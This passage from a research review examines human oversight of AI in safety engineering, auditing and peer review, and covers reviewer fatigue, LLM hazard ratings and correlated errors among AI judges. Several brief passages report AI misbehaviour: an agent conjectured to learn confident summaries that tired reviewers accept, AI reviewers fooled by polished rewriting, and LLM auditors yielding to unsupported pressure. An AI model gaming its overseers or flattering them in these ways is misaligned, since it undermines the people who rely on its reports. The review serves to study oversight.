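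Participants who fixed the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't show that slower reviewing would have caught more. The successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, so software that measures diligence by counting clicks would have rated them badly.

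A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but if alertness fades this quickly, planting one mistake a month would measure an engineer's attention but do little to maintain it.

Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three programs had actually performed. Everyone received this feedback, so the gain could equally be due to practice. The gain is consistent with Berger and colleagues' suggestion that people work better with AI if they learn when they were wrong.

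A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. People found the existing display, which listed every step, long and tiresome. They missed small errors that changed the result, such as one in the price of a family's aquarium passes, which came out wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

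When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A tidy hazard analysis can lead reviewers to make the same mistake. Each study had only 12 people, so the researchers may have missed a modest benefit from the new display. But a company should not assume that its engineers will catch more errors with an interface they find clearer.

### Workload and time pressure

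Every arrangement that protects the engineer's judgement uses more of her time, which the company hoped to save. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice from the AI. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made experts rely more on the AI, and the resulting errors were larger.

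The AI still improved the experts' performance on average and offset some of the harm from the time limit, so a hurried expert may do better with an AI than without one. The risk is that the company sees the improvement and gives her even less time.

*Queue & AI* (2026) describes a similar problem mathematically. In its model, a reviewer checks an AI's draft only if the risk of an error seems high enough to justify the time. As the queue grows, she needs to see a higher risk before she checks, so she passes drafts that she would otherwise have checked. Busy periods often bring harder cases too, so she checks less when checking would catch the most errors. She skips checks to make the best use of too little time, not out of laziness or bias, so training her to be more careful would not help much, but limiting the number of files per day might.

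Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that reviewing an agent's work wears people down. The agent asks for one approval after another and produces more text than anyone can read, so reviewers stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time they also lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work. If developers then use those approvals to train the next version, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers accept. The paper draws on other people's studies and has no experiment of its own, and its claim about training in particular is a conjecture.

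Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule adaptation out.

Their remedies include recording a judgement before seeing the AI's, compulsory breaks, rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work, and keeping people who profit from an approval away from the decision. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. An engineer could produce that pattern by becoming careless or by becoming good at the job, and planting errors for the engineer to catch would help to show which. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such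 monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

Reviewing can also be dull. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing odd cases gave them a sense of community, but they still doubted that the work mattered. Reviewers who never hear what happened to their objections have little reason to keep making them, though the study did not measure how many mistakes the tutors missed.

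AI can save reviewers time without having all of them start from its answer. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) compares designs for judging scientific papers. Conventionally, four people each write a full review. In the proposed design, two people write full reviews, which an AI then checks, and two others check a critique that the AI has written. The reviewers' total work falls by a quarter if checking takes half as long as a full review, but there is no saving if careful checking takes just as long. This estimate doesn't include the time the editor spends reconciling the results.

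The pump company could copy this by having one engineer analyse the pump from scratch while another reviews the AI's draft. The first engineer would stay independent, and comparing the two analyses would show how much the draft had narrowed the second engineer's search. If the company can afford only one engineer, and she is better than the AI, she should probably list the hazards herself before opening the draft. If the AI is better, the case for that order is weaker and depends more on having someone who can explain the judgement than on catching more hazards.

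| Arrangement | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, person reviews | Little extra time, but the reviewer may search less widely | Did at least as well as human first when the AI was stronger (Everett and colleagues); left people more exposed to bad advice (Yan) |
| Person and AI work separately, then someone merges the results | A full human analysis, plus the merging | Strong results in face matching, which Kokje and colleagues cite; shared mistakes remain (Edakoth and colleagues) |
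| AI does clerical work only | Smaller savings, and a boundary to police | Only the assumed figures in Siddique's model |
| Person judges first, AI looks for gaps | A full human analysis, plus a revision | Protected trainees from bad advice (Yan); the AI may echo the person (Everett and colleagues) |
| Person judges first, sees the AI's answer only if they disagree | A human judgement on every case | No clear gain in accuracy over showing every answer; no alert for shared mistakes (Kokje and colleagues) |
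| Some people review from scratch, others check the AI's work | Several reviewers, plus someone to reconcile them | A calculation of workload, not of accuracy (*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*) |

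## How well does AI assess safety-critical engineering work?

Whether the engineer should start from the AI's draft depends partly on whether the engineer or the AI is better at finding hazards. Researchers have only recently begun to test language models on realistic engineering documents.

### What a reviewer looks for

Engineers can do a hazard analysis in several ways. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the parts of a product and ask how each could fail. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they concentrate on commands, because a complex system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. For a command such as "deliver a dose", they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or stopped too soon or went on too long. If one of these could lead to harm, they record it as an unsafe control action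 and write a constraint to prevent it.

The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, also requires engineers to rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often a car is in that situation and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and determines how strict the safety requirements are. Events below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures.

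An assurance case uses the hazard analysis as part of a larger argument. It makes a main claim, such as "this pump is acceptably safe for use on a ward", and supports it with narrower claims, which are in turn supported by test results and other evidence. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The reviewer usually knows less about the system than its builders, and may spend so long working out what the argument is that she checks only its presentation.

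The standard for the notation divides a review into four steps, each harder than the one before:

1. Comprehension: find each claim, and the argument and evidence that are meant to support it.
2. Form: look for structural errors, such as circular arguments and claims with nothing beneath them.
3. Expressive sufficiency: check that the argument is complete and clear enough for a reader to understand.
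4. Criticism and defeat: decide whether the evidence is convincing, and look for reasons to doubt it.

Engineers call such a reason a defeater. Suppose the case claims that the pump never delivers too much of a drug, and cites a laboratory test. A report of an overdose on a ward would rebut the claim. Learning that the laboratory tested the pump only at bed height would undercut the evidence without showing that the claim is false. An assurance case that never considers pump height could easily pass the first three steps, so the fourth matters most for safety.

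### Four models review four assurance cases

Yu and colleagues turned the four steps into rules that a language model could follow. Each rule specified what to look for and required the model to name the element at fault, explain the fault and suggest a repair. For the last step, the model also had to state a defeater and the element it attacked. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. The first only described the step, the second added the rules as step-by-step instructions, and the third added an example of a review done by a person.

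GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four published assurance cases in this way. One case was for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, and another was for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models did every review five times, producing 960 reviews in total. Two of the researchers agreed on rating guidelines, and one of them then rated every review on how informative it was, how coherent it was (which mainly meant free of invented facts) and how useful it would be to the people writing the case.

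The table gives averages over the four steps for the prompt with the worked example, which worked best for most models. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.53 |

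DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. When the prompt only described the step, DeepSeek-R1's overall rating was 2.92, worse than any overall rating in the table. Without detailed instructions, the models tended to write comments that could apply to almost any assurance case.

Even the best reviews were more informative than useful. DeepSeek-R1 was most useful for checking form, where its usefulness rating was 1.9 (lower is better), compared with 3.0 for criticising the argument. Checking form needs little knowledge of pumps or cars, and ordinary software could do parts of it.

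The assurance case for the painkiller pump contains an unsupported claim that the design mitigates "overinfusion". DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and requested test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini identified it too, but wrongly reported that the claim about "underinfusion" was also unsupported. The case's writers had labelled both claims G3, which seems to have caused the error. GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in one of its reviews, but no model did so consistently. All four models sometimes overlooked unsupported claims and referred to parts of the case that didn't exist. They also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers hadn't given them, which a reviewer with those documents would recognise as a false alarm.

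The models also gave each case a mark, from 1 for perfect to 5 for totally flawed. Their average marks were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Four cases are too few to measure agreement precisely, but a company that used these marks to approve or reject assurance cases could have got a different decision by switching models.

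Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can help human reviewers but cannot replace them. The models' errors are a good reason for caution, but no human reviewed the same cases, and an engineer with two days to review 500 pages might miss more unsupported claims than DeepSeek-R1 did. Yu and colleagues also don't report what share of the real faults the models found, because nobody had a full list.

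### From ChatGPT to GPT-5.5

Siddique collects several results from early experiments with hazard analysis, and models have improved a great deal since then. In 2023, Diemert and Weber found that 64% of ChatGPT's responses contained useful information. A later study of STPA found that about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 wrote needed correction by an expert. Another group tested four models on hazard and operability studies, a method used in chemical plants and other process industries, and the share of valid scenarios ranged from 19% to 37%.

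Most research since then has also tested small examples. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering, published between 2023 and 2026. Of these, 38 relied mainly on writing a good prompt, and 26 discussed ideas without fully building anything. The models often missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and suggested weak protective measures. Many studies used public examples, which may have been in the models' training data.

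Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, avoided some of these problems by using 3,000 cases from real car projects. In every case a car accelerates when it shouldn't, but the traffic, weather and road conditions vary. Certified safety engineers had analysed the cases in workshops. The researchers gave 1,000 of the cases to nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, and asked them to describe the hazard and then give the risk ratings.

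Most models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming who was at risk. But no model scored above 0.2 for how closely it matched the engineers' account of how the fault would lead to an accident. Wu and colleagues call the models' descriptions plausible, and they may be, but on this measure they were very different from the engineers'. Some of the gap may not be due to the models. In one example, the model lost credit for describing a straight road when the engineers had described a downhill one, but the paper's summary of the scenario doesn't mention a slope.

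The models did worse on the risk ratings, which the researchers scored with macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare risk levels as much weight as common ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 for the ASIL. A short set of fixed rules, such as giving any collision with a pedestrian the highest severity rating, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

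Judging what a driver could do was especially hard. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought that most drivers could avoid a collision and gave the case ASIL B. The model rated it as nearly uncontrollable, which raised it to ASIL D, the strictest level. That mistake would cost the manufacturer money. The models also made the opposite mistake, which could kill people. When the researchers asked for an immediate answer, the models labelled 14.9% of the cases that needed ASIL A, B or C as needing no special safety measures. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%.

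Step-by-step instructions helped the models that Yu and colleagues tested, but those instructions mainly covered how to report a fault, and more detailed reports were rated higher. Asking for reasoning can therefore produce a better-looking review but a worse safety rating. Average accuracy can hide this problem. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out its reasoning, it gave the right ASIL more often (44.6% of the time, up from 38.7%), but its macro-F1, which counts every risk level equally, fell from 0.259 to 0.202.

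These results are strong evidence against letting any of the nine models set an ASIL alone. But they don't show how the models compare with an individual engineer, because no engineer rated the test cases from scratch. The models also had only three examples of how these companies apply the standard, whereas an employee would have seen hundreds.

In the same study, AI did much better as an assessor. Wu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6-Max, grade the hazard descriptions, and its grades on 180 outputs correlated with those of certified engineers at about 0.8 to 0.95. However, the model was given the engineers' own answer. AI may be able to tell whether an analysis matches a good one, but a manufacturer with a new pump doesn't have a good analysis to give it.

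AI can also do well when the answer can be calculated from physics. In *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), the systems engineer Siyuan Ji showed Anthropic's Claude a requirement from the official specification of SysML, a language for describing engineered systems. It required a car to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. Claude worked out that this would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can achieve on any surface. Anyone can check that figure with a calculator, so it hardly matters how Claude arrived at it. Claude could not say why the limit was 10 metres, because nobody had recorded the reason.

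Software around the model can compensate for some of its weaknesses. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues lists each command with the four ways it could be unsafe, so the model doesn't have to come up with every possibility itself. For each one, the model has to describe a danger or explain why there isn't one. This would have helped with a forgotten command, but not with a hazard that involves no command, such as a nurse mounting the pump too high. The tool found more when it used better models. When the researchers had it analyse its own design, a strong pair of models produced text covering 18 of 21 principles for good analysis, compared with 12 for a weaker pair. But a program counted a principle as covered if certain words appeared, so these scores don't show that the reasoning was sound.

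### Work without an answer key

Siddique argues that benchmarks will remain poor because safety analysis has no single right answer.

How dangerous a fault is depends on the setting. If a robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the danger is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a clinic where patients can't move away quickly, and critical in the home of someone with dementia. This is a good objection to testing a model on "unexpected arm movement" without saying where the robot is, but not to a test that describes the setting, as the car study did. The engineer's judgement also carries authority only to the extent that she knows the setting. A model that has processed a thousand incident reports may give a more accurate account of how nurses hang pumps than an engineer who has never visited a ward.

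An analysis may also be incomplete without anyone knowing. Some failures are discovered only through accidents, years after the design is final, and companies often keep their accident records private. Benchmarks can therefore test only whether a model finds hazards that are already known or that the testers planted. A model that misses many of those is unlikely to be good at finding unknown ones.

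Siddique argues that AI lacks judgement because people develop judgement by making predictions and seeing what happens. But safety engineers seldom find out whether they were right, so most have had little chance to develop judgement that way either. The argument is much stronger for engineers who investigate accidents or repair equipment, because they regularly find out what went wrong.

Lastly, experts disagree. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. That is probably true, but the trees might contain the same hazards in a different order. The disagreements that matter for approval are those about a serious hazard or about whether the analysis is adequate.

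The evidence on how far human experts agree with each other is mixed. When two engineers independently checked the labels for the car study, they agreed on about 90%, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But they had trained together on the definitions and were checking existing ratings, so they may have agreed partly because they started from the same answer. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts agreed only weakly about which of the defeaters a language model had written for a safety case were good. Criticising an argument leaves more room for disagreement than applying a rating scale, and it is also the step where the models in Yu's study were only moderately useful.

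If experts often disagree about what is adequate, the engineer can't claim the final say just by being right where the AI is wrong. In some technical work, she may not even be the better judge. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) compared nine people with 29 models on 40 questions about what to do when industrial equipment shows signs of a fault. The people averaged 45.0% and the models 56.0%. Seven models beat the best person, who scored 67.5%, though with so few questions none of those leads was statistically clear. The paper leaves a larger study with qualified specialists to future work, and choosing a repair is a narrower task than judging a safety case. Even so, companies should test whether their engineers outperform AI instead of assuming it.

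Disagreement isn't a reason to hand the decision to the AI, however. A model's verdict is one more opinion, and the models in Yu's study disagreed with one another about as much as if they had marked at random. Where several answers are defensible, somebody has to choose one and defend it. The case for leaving this to the engineer then rests less on greater accuracy than on her willingness to explain the choice and her duty to answer for it.

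### Where engineers draw the line

Researchers who build AI tools for engineers nearly always leave that choice to a person. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a system that generates accident scenarios by combining factors from NASA's collection of incident reports. The system is meant to give analysts ideas, not to estimate how likely an accident is, and experts review everything it produces.

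The clearest survey of this practice comes from building systems. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of LLMs in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They sorted the uses into four levels:

- The model advises and a person decides.
- The model produces something, such as code or a report, and a person reviews it before use.
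- The model acts alone where little is at stake, for example by changing an office's temperature setting.
- The model acts alone where safety is at stake, for example by shutting down a boiler in an emergency.

Only four studies were at the third level, and none were at the last. Neubauer and colleagues see this as sensible restraint by researchers. They point to a model that, after extra training, identified faults in air-handling equipment almost perfectly but still gave unreliable explanations of the causes. The model also needed retraining for other types of equipment.

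Restraint may not be the only reason. Some of the systems take seconds or minutes to respond, which is too slow for much of the equipment they would control. The field is also at an early stage; the review counts three studies as close to practical use and none as ready for it. A lack of published studies also doesn't prove that no company has tried it. Most importantly, these systems run equipment or help people to run it, and a company might be willing to let an AI judge documents even if it would not let one help run a boiler.

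For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields that included cars, defence, banking and underwater robots. Nearly all currently keep a person in the loop, and many expect to loosen supervision as they gain confidence. One consultant on underwater vehicles, who wanted to "incrementally release the human", described a test in which engineers had given a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The vehicle went off course at the third obstacle, and a fail-safe had to stop it.

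Several interviewees said that checking AI output took more time than their reviewers had. A telecoms architect wanted the AI that checks work to be separate from the AI that produces it, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only ones to test their own code. A separate checker might reduce the reviewers' workload, but two models can still miss the same errors. An architect of driver-assistance systems, which have to fail less than once in a hundred million hours, thought the industry did not yet have methods to justify trusting AI at that level. Most of the interviewees were talking about writing software, so their views are only indirect evidence about safety assessors.

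*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues against making a person review everything an AI contributes, because this doesn't settle which kind of check each task needs. It proposes that engineers decide how the AI takes part in each piece of work and what evidence its output needs. If the evidence falls short, they should reject the output, use a fallback they chose beforehand or refer it to someone with the authority to decide. This rule is useful because it stops output from being accepted merely because nobody objected. For the pump, arithmetic might need only an automatic check, while the claim that the list of hazards is complete would go to the engineer.

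### The engineer's seal

Some engineers have a personal duty that goes beyond their employer's rules. US states license professional engineers, who sign and seal documents such as bridge plans. An engineer may generally seal only work that she did herself or that others did under her "responsible charge", meaning that she directed it closely enough to make the important decisions. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics also forbids members to sign plans that they did not direct and control, or plans on subjects in which they are not competent.

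The duty doesn't stop an engineer from using AI. She has always been able to seal calculations that a junior colleague did and a computer checked. If she chooses the method, tells the AI what to examine, checks its reasoning and settles the doubtful points, she can reasonably claim to have directed the work. But if she only reads through a finished analysis for mistakes, she has reviewed the work without directing it, even if she finds them all. This is stricter than most rules on human oversight, which require only that a person could have intervened. It also counts against having the AI draft and the engineer review, unless she has shaped the draft from the start.

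The competence requirement also bars engineers from relying on AI to seal work outside their expertise. A bridge engineer can't seal the analysis of a chemical plant by relying on an AI for the chemistry, because she couldn't tell whether the chemistry was right.

Many US states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer from licensing, so the pump company's safety engineer may well have no licence and no seal. Her duty then comes from her contract, her company's procedures and the rules for medical devices. If she signed an analysis that she hadn't really judged, she could lose her job, but perhaps not her right to practise.

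Professional guidance on how to build AI into the work itself is less developed. According to Ji, the International Council on Systems Engineering's 2021 long-term vision treats AI as a way to improve engineers' tools, not as a participant whose contributions need their own rules. Ji wants engineering methods to require that everything an AI writes be labelled and treated as a proposal until a named person has reviewed it and accepted it into the record.

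Ji argues that this would leave existing accountability for safety intact, because a named human would make every assertion. Engineers already rely on software whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as a qualified person verifies the results. Tool qualification covers what that verification requires. The comparison works well for the impossible braking distance, which a person can verify in a minute, but less well for a claim that an analysis has left nothing out, because the person who accepts that claim may have no practical way to verify it. She would then be recorded as accountable for a judgement she was never able to make.

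### A nuclear regulator's reviewers

Regulators, who may catch problems that a company's engineers miss, have started to use AI too. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Graham (2026) reports on its use at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening reviews while the agency tested how far automated tools could improve its work. Faster reviews are valuable because slow ones delay safe reactors as well as dangerous ones. But reviewers can also save months by reading less, so the time saved would be more informative alongside a count of the problems they found with and without AI.

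US law gives the commission the power to grant a reactor licence, so the decision remains with people. In practice, the commission relies on its staff's technical findings, so, as at the FDA, a lot depends on how much of an application the staff read themselves.

Applicants may use AI for the same licence. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an AI agent that prepares input for a program the commission uses in licensing to simulate how heat and coolant move through a reactor. Before writing the final input file, the agent lists every value it has extracted, with the source, so that an engineer can correct and approve the list. She remains responsible for the result. This design is sensible because she can check each number against a document, but it gives her less help with a value that the agent failed to look for. If the regulator's AI tends to overlook the same kind of omission, the application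 will have passed two reviews that were less independent than they appeared.

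## How do AI reviews compare with human ones in science and auditing?

A second review adds little if it misses the same faults as the first, which could happen when a nuclear regulator and an applicant rely on similar AI. Safety engineers have hardly any data on how often two reviews miss the same faults. Scientists have much more, because several people usually review the same paper and some journals publish the reviews.

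### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

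The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and they didn't replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members and area chairs decided which papers should go forward. They could read every review, and each paper had at least two from humans by then. Authors whose papers went forward could reply to every review, including the AI's. The pump company's nearest equivalent is an AI that lists possible gaps in a hazard analysis and leaves the engineer to decide whether they matter.

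The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors and raising points the respondent hadn't considered. They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

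Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Perhaps the AI's points were mostly minor, or reviewers had already made up their minds. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. This is consistent with a separate test using 783 planted flaws, in which the system found 76% of the correctness flaws but only 45% of the significance flaws. The stage that looked specifically for significance flaws had found 53%, so the system left some of them out of the final review.

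In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that AAAI didn't require authors to answer each of the AI's criticisms, whereas journals normally do. Thirty trivial points are harmless if the author can ignore them, but answering them can take days. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle in a realistic setting.

### Grading the criticisms one by one

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers' criticisms were right, which a survey of whether people liked a review can't show. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could also open the papers' data and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether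 it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

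The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct points tended to matter more. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was clearly more than chance. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so people may have included weaker points that the AI had to leave out. However, GPT-5.4 did equally well in a later test with a limit of fifteen, although an AI graded that test.

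About a quarter of the AI's criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. Of these, 81.8% were correct, about the same as for criticisms that a person had also made (84.4%), though they were somewhat less likely to be highly significant. Some of them came from work that people rarely have time to do. GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a quantum physics paper with its code and showed that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the paper had used. The scientist who graded this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

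The AI reviewers' most common weakness was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to let outsiders reproduce the analysis. The grader replied that the research centre CERN keeps this information internally and that nobody expects authors to publish it. This supports the claim that human reviewers contribute context, though someone could write down CERN's practice and give it to the AI. In 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI had called something missing when it was in the paper, a mistake that knowledge of the field would not prevent.

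Newer models may do better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with well-paid experts who had reviewed 124 draft papers for a university service. The AI did better on every measure, and it made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. But the main judge was another AI, GPT-5.5. To test whether it simply preferred AI prose, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also asked former journal editors to judge a sample. Li replies that AI models reason in similar ways and that editors who hadn't read the papers closely couldn't judge the reviews' scientific depth. The first objection is more serious, because if GPT-5.5 misses the same kinds of mistakes as Claude, it will accept some that a specialist would catch.

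### How alike are AI reviewers?

Kim and colleagues also paired criticisms from different reviews of the same paper. Both made the same criticism of the same part of the paper in 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers, 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI, and 20.9% of pairs from two AIs. An AI judged which criticisms matched, after its matching was checked against pairs that people had labelled.

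The gap between 20.9% for AI reviews and 3.4% for human ones exaggerates how much more alike the AI reviews were, because counting matching pairs of points makes short reviews look more similar. If two identical reviews had four points each, 4 of the 16 possible pairs would match (25%), but with nine points each, only 9 of 81 would (11%). Adjusting roughly for average length, each point in a human review has about 0.3 counterparts in another human review, compared with about 0.9 for AI reviews. The AIs therefore repeat each other about three times as much as people do, rather than six.

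Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would only slightly reduce the variety of criticisms. A single AI made about 27% of the criticisms in a given human review, close to the 26% that another human made. An all-AI panel would reduce variety more. Three AIs together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that people had criticised, but made only 46% of the criticisms people had made. If the three had found problems independently of each other, that figure would have been about 61%. Some of the shortfall would also occur with three people, because every reviewer finds the obvious problems.

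Agreement isn't bad in itself, since two AIs may both raise a problem because it is the most serious one. The danger is that they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with models that had to pick the better of two answers. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

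n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Buying a second AI from a different supplier may therefore provide less of an independent check than a manager would hope.

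*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models were worth about two independent judges at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because they shared errors. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong. Human annotators also shared errors, but less so, and were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges by the same measure.

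In the earlier example, the pump company's AI misses one gap in ten and a second reviewer misses one in five. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 2% of the gaps. If the second reviewer is another AI and the correlation between their misses is 0.56, both miss 8.7%, so the second review hardly helps. An engineer's review is likewise worth adding only while she and the AI tend to miss different hazards, and nobody has measured how often they miss the same ones.

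When reviewers must choose between two verdicts, combining ones that make different errors does not always make the group more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that a mix of leading and weaker models provided far more independent information than three leading models from different companies, but its majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%). A weak reviewer is more useful for adding to a list of gaps than for voting on whether to approve the pump.

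Changing how an AI reviewer checks a paper may help more than changing the model. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers to test twelve AI reviewers. On the astrophysics papers, a system that had to open the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

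Authors can also exploit traits that AI reviewers share. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to rewrite papers without improving the science, and scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. A manufacturer could polish a weak hazard analysis in the same way, and a second AI reviewer might overrate it just as easily as the first.

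Keeping human reviewers alongside an AI one doesn't guarantee independent reviews, because the humans may use AI themselves. At ICML, another large conference, some reviewers had to follow a complete ban on LLMs. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of them admitted in a survey to using one anyway.

### When the reviewer influences the AI

Independence can also fail in the other direction, if the AI defers to the person who is supposed to check it. Auditing is a good place to look for this because much of the work is estimation. For example, an auditor has to judge how much of what customers owe a company will never be paid. If management sets aside too little for these losses, profits look better than they are.

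Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave LLMs the role of a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for unpaid debts, but the audit team had calculated about $1.95 million from past rates. After the LLM made its own estimate, it received a message saying that someone had reviewed the estimate, thought it was too high or too low, and wanted the LLM to reconsider. This person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The message gave no reason or new information.

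Wang ran six such cases on eight models, some at several reasoning levels, for a total of twelve settings and 9,050 follow-up messages. Under auditing standards, an estimate should change when new evidence arrives, and an opinion isn't evidence. The table shows how often six of the models changed their estimates after receiving only an opinion. The message "too high" pushes the estimate towards management's figure.

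| Model | Partner says "too high" | Partner says "too low" | CFO says "too high" | CFO says "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
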